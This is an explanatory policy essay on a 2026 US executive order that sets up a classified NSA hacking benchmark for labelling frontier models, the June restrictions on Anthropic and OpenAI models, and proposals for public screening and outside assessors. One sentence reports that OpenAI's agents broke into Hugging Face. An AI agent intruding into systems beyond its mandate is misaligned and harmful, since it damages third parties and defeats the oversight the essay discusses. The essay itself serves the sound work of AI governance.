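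Early access is also more useful against hacking than against most other dangers. A software company that learns of a flaw a month before attackers do can often patch it, but a month is too short to develop a vaccine against a new pathogen. The order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, and the White House launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE. Hacking is also fairly easy to score, because a break-in either works or fails. But the class covers only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking would fall outside it even if the model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

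An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each model. Trump rejected it in May, hours before the planned signing, because he didn't want to hold back America's lead over China. The final order allows up to 30 days, which White House adviser David Sacks welcomed because companies could take part without delaying their releases. METR needs one or two weeks for an evaluation, so 30 days should be enough to run a benchmark, though not to patch thousands of flaws.

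### How a model gets the label

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to build "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The decision belongs to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, who must consult the National Cyber Director and others. Read literally, this decision is the choice of threshold, but commentators, including the Federation of American Scientists in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), take it to include deciding whether each model is covered.

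The same departments had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which the developer can help to choose. These partners receive the model before the public, and the order doesn't limit how long the public then has to wait.

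Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Under section 5, the order creates no rights enforceable in court and preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Section 3(c) therefore didn't stop the Commerce Department from using one of those powers ten days later.

### The June restrictions

On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive, and Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing for the framework's release, says in a court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), that the government had never used export controls this way before. Mythos 5 returned first for trusted partners whose names remain undisclosed, and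 the bureau lifted the controls on 30 June.

In the same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted partners at the government's request, though the government issued no public order. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026), the Anthropic shutdown lasted 19 days and the limited release of GPT-5.6 lasted two weeks. Roughly 100 organisations had approved access, and the government published no criteria for approval.

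The new framework can't be the reason for either restriction, because it wasn't due until August. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for hacking, but outsiders don't know whether officials used a similar measure. Universities, health systems and banks that had built services on Anthropic's models found that a government decision could cut them off without warning.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice. That description fits the events of June better than the order itself. A developer can legally refuse to hand over its next model, but it now knows how quickly the Commerce Department can act against a model already on sale.

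### A framework that few people have read

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but would stay private. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft.

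Officials presented the framework to selected companies the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses a national security risk, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the government's review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

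Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so companies largely have to rely on memory. One person familiar with the talks summed up the definition as "you know what I mean", according to a second Axios *Scoop* (September 2026).

Because the framework excludes open models, the class doesn't depend on capability alone. If two models score the same on the NSA's test and only one has public weights, the framework covers only the closed one, even though the developer of the open one can't withdraw it or keep its safeguards in place. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy argued in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Chinese developers would be unlikely to give the NSA early access, but American companies release open models too. Officials told the industry that they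 were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

The details remained secret through the autumn. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. Protect Democracy's lawsuit produced 132 pages in September, nearly all blacked out, and Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials. In early November the National Cyber Director's office declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement reached in September. The Information outlines the office's letter in *Trump Administration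 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

CAISI, the government's civilian tester, has also stopped publishing its assessments and has no permanent head. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) this autumn. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

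A separate White House accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, may bring in some outside checking. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes it as voluntary commitments on controls and audits. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The announcement doesn't mention the NSA's threshold.

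### What secrecy protects

A developer is much less likely to have trained on secret tasks that the NSA keeps on its own computers than on public ones such as those in SWE-bench Verified. A developer that doesn't know the threshold also can't aim for a score just below it.

Publishing the tasks could also help attackers. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, is otherwise critical of the order but accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which kinds of attack the government can detect. This reason for secrecy is stronger for hacking than for most abilities, because a realistic hacking task may contain an unpatched flaw in a real product.

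Unlike compute, the test is also tied to a particular danger. Wren, the invented model, falls below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in US state laws but could still exceed the NSA's threshold on the test. Its official score would depend on how many tokens the NSA let it use, and nobody outside the government knows that limit.

The NSA also needs access to Wren before it can test it. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, warned developers, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right about models on the market, which the NSA can test like any other customer, but before release the agency normally cannot test a model unless the developer cooperates. The Congressional Research Service also points to gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

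### What secrecy costs

A developer can't run a test it hasn't seen on its own model. The order lets officials share assessments "as appropriate", and Hickok notes that developers without a security clearance may never learn how their models scored. Companies can run their own hacking tests, but they don't know what score on them would match the NSA's threshold.

Mistakes in the test are also harder to find. OpenAI's engineers could read the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which let them show that 82 had serious faults. If the NSA's benchmark has similar faults, or has become saturated, only people with clearance could discover it. The Federation of American Scientists makes the related criticism that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it, with no outside expert to catch errors.

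Publication also matters for appeals. Dyson could challenge the EU's vacuum cleaner test in court because the Commission had published the method. An American developer would struggle to challenge a secret benchmark, even if a court agreed to hear the case under another law. De Mooy proposes that the government give developers a written explanation, with only narrow redactions, and let them appeal to a different authority. She would also set a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power.

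Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller developers and those that publish their weights worry that a few large companies are shaping the rules. Only a handful attended the briefing. Trusted partners also gain a commercial advantage from using a strong model before their competitors. Protect Democracy fears that officials will reward some companies and punish others. No public evidence shows that officials have used the label this way, but without published criteria such a claim would be hard to prove or disprove.

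Some dangers also appear before anyone runs the benchmark. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Axios reported that the framework had no process for companies to tell the public about incidents caused by unreleased models.

A benchmark may also miss new kinds of attack. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies confirmed that American AI companies had made discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. A test made up of network break-ins could give a low score to a model that was mainly good at the mathematics of breaking cryptography, and outsiders can't check whether the NSA's test covers that skill.

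### A public screen with a secret test behind it

Export controls are a precedent for keeping the test secret without leaving companies to guess. De Mooy points out that for decades the US government published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that triggered its controls but kept its assessment methods classified, so exporters could look up whether they needed permission. De Mooy suggests doing the same for AI, with a public screen based on compute or capability that developers can check themselves and classified tests for the models it flags.

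Key length is a much better measure than any available for AI. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so a 64-bit key takes 256 times as many attempts as a 56-bit one. The manufacturer chooses the length and anyone can verify it. Training compute doesn't track hacking ability in any comparable way, and leaked answers would make a public hacking benchmark less reliable. But an AI screen doesn't need to be as precise as key length if it only triggers another test.

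Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, 10 of which are dangerously good at hacking. The screen flags 9 of the dangerous models and 27 of the 90 harmless ones, so the NSA tests 36 models. Its secret test identifies 8 of the 9 dangerous models and wrongly labels 1 of the 27 harmless ones as dangerous. If the NSA had tested all 100 with the same error rates, it would have found about 9 dangerous models and wrongly labelled about 3 harmless ones. The screen therefore saves 64 tests but misses about one more dangerous model.

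For a danger this serious, the government should set the screen low enough to flag nearly every dangerous model, even if the NSA then has to test many more harmless ones. Developers could still train a model to stay just below a published number, so the government would also need the power to call in models that the screen misses, as the European Commission can. De Mooy also wants officials to be able to update the criteria and to reassess a model when further training materially changes it. The government could also publish the secret test's token budget and the kinds of task it includes without revealing the tasks themselves.

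### Outside assessors

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists recommended keeping the benchmark classified but letting outsiders examine it. It proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, relevant staff and contracts with the department. They don't depend on money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a model gets the label. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for federal use.

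This would be a good way to catch technical errors, but it would protect less against political pressure, because the centres depend on funding from the department that includes the NSA. An extra assessor would also take up time in a review that lasts only 30 days, so the centres would do better to check the benchmark in advance than to repeat each test.

The federation's other recommendation is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) consult the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, and publish criteria for trusted-partner access based on the function an organisation performs. A rural hospital or water company could then see whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could point to the rule it had met. Publishing these criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark, so the case for keeping them secret is weak.

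### The American and European designs

The EU also defines its class by capability, but in practice a compute figure decides who has to come forward.

| Question | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| What defines the class? | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Hacking ability above a classified threshold |
| Who measures? | The provider counts its own compute, and the Commission can check or designate | The US government, with the NSA Director deciding |
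| When? | Before training, from planned compute | Once there is a model to test, ideally close to release |
| What can a borderline developer know in advance? | The threshold, the counting rules and how to contest the result | Whatever officials choose to share |
| Can the developer object? | Yes, with evidence | The order provides no appeal |
| What follows? | Legal duties and possible fines | Voluntary early access for the government |

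Suppose a company plans to train a closed model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and expects it to be good at hacking. In Europe, the company can calculate before training that it will have to notify the Commission, and it can prepare evidence if it thinks the model will be less capable than the best models. In the United States, it can compare its own test results with those of GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5, which the government restricted in June. This comparison is only a rough guide, because nobody has publicly explained either restriction in terms of a score.

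The company could also ask the government. Officials have encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, so the company might get its answer only after paying for the training and choosing a launch date. But an early test can understate a model's ability, as it would have for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which became much better at hacking through reinforcement learning. A public screen would give the company an early warning, and the NSA could still test the finished model.
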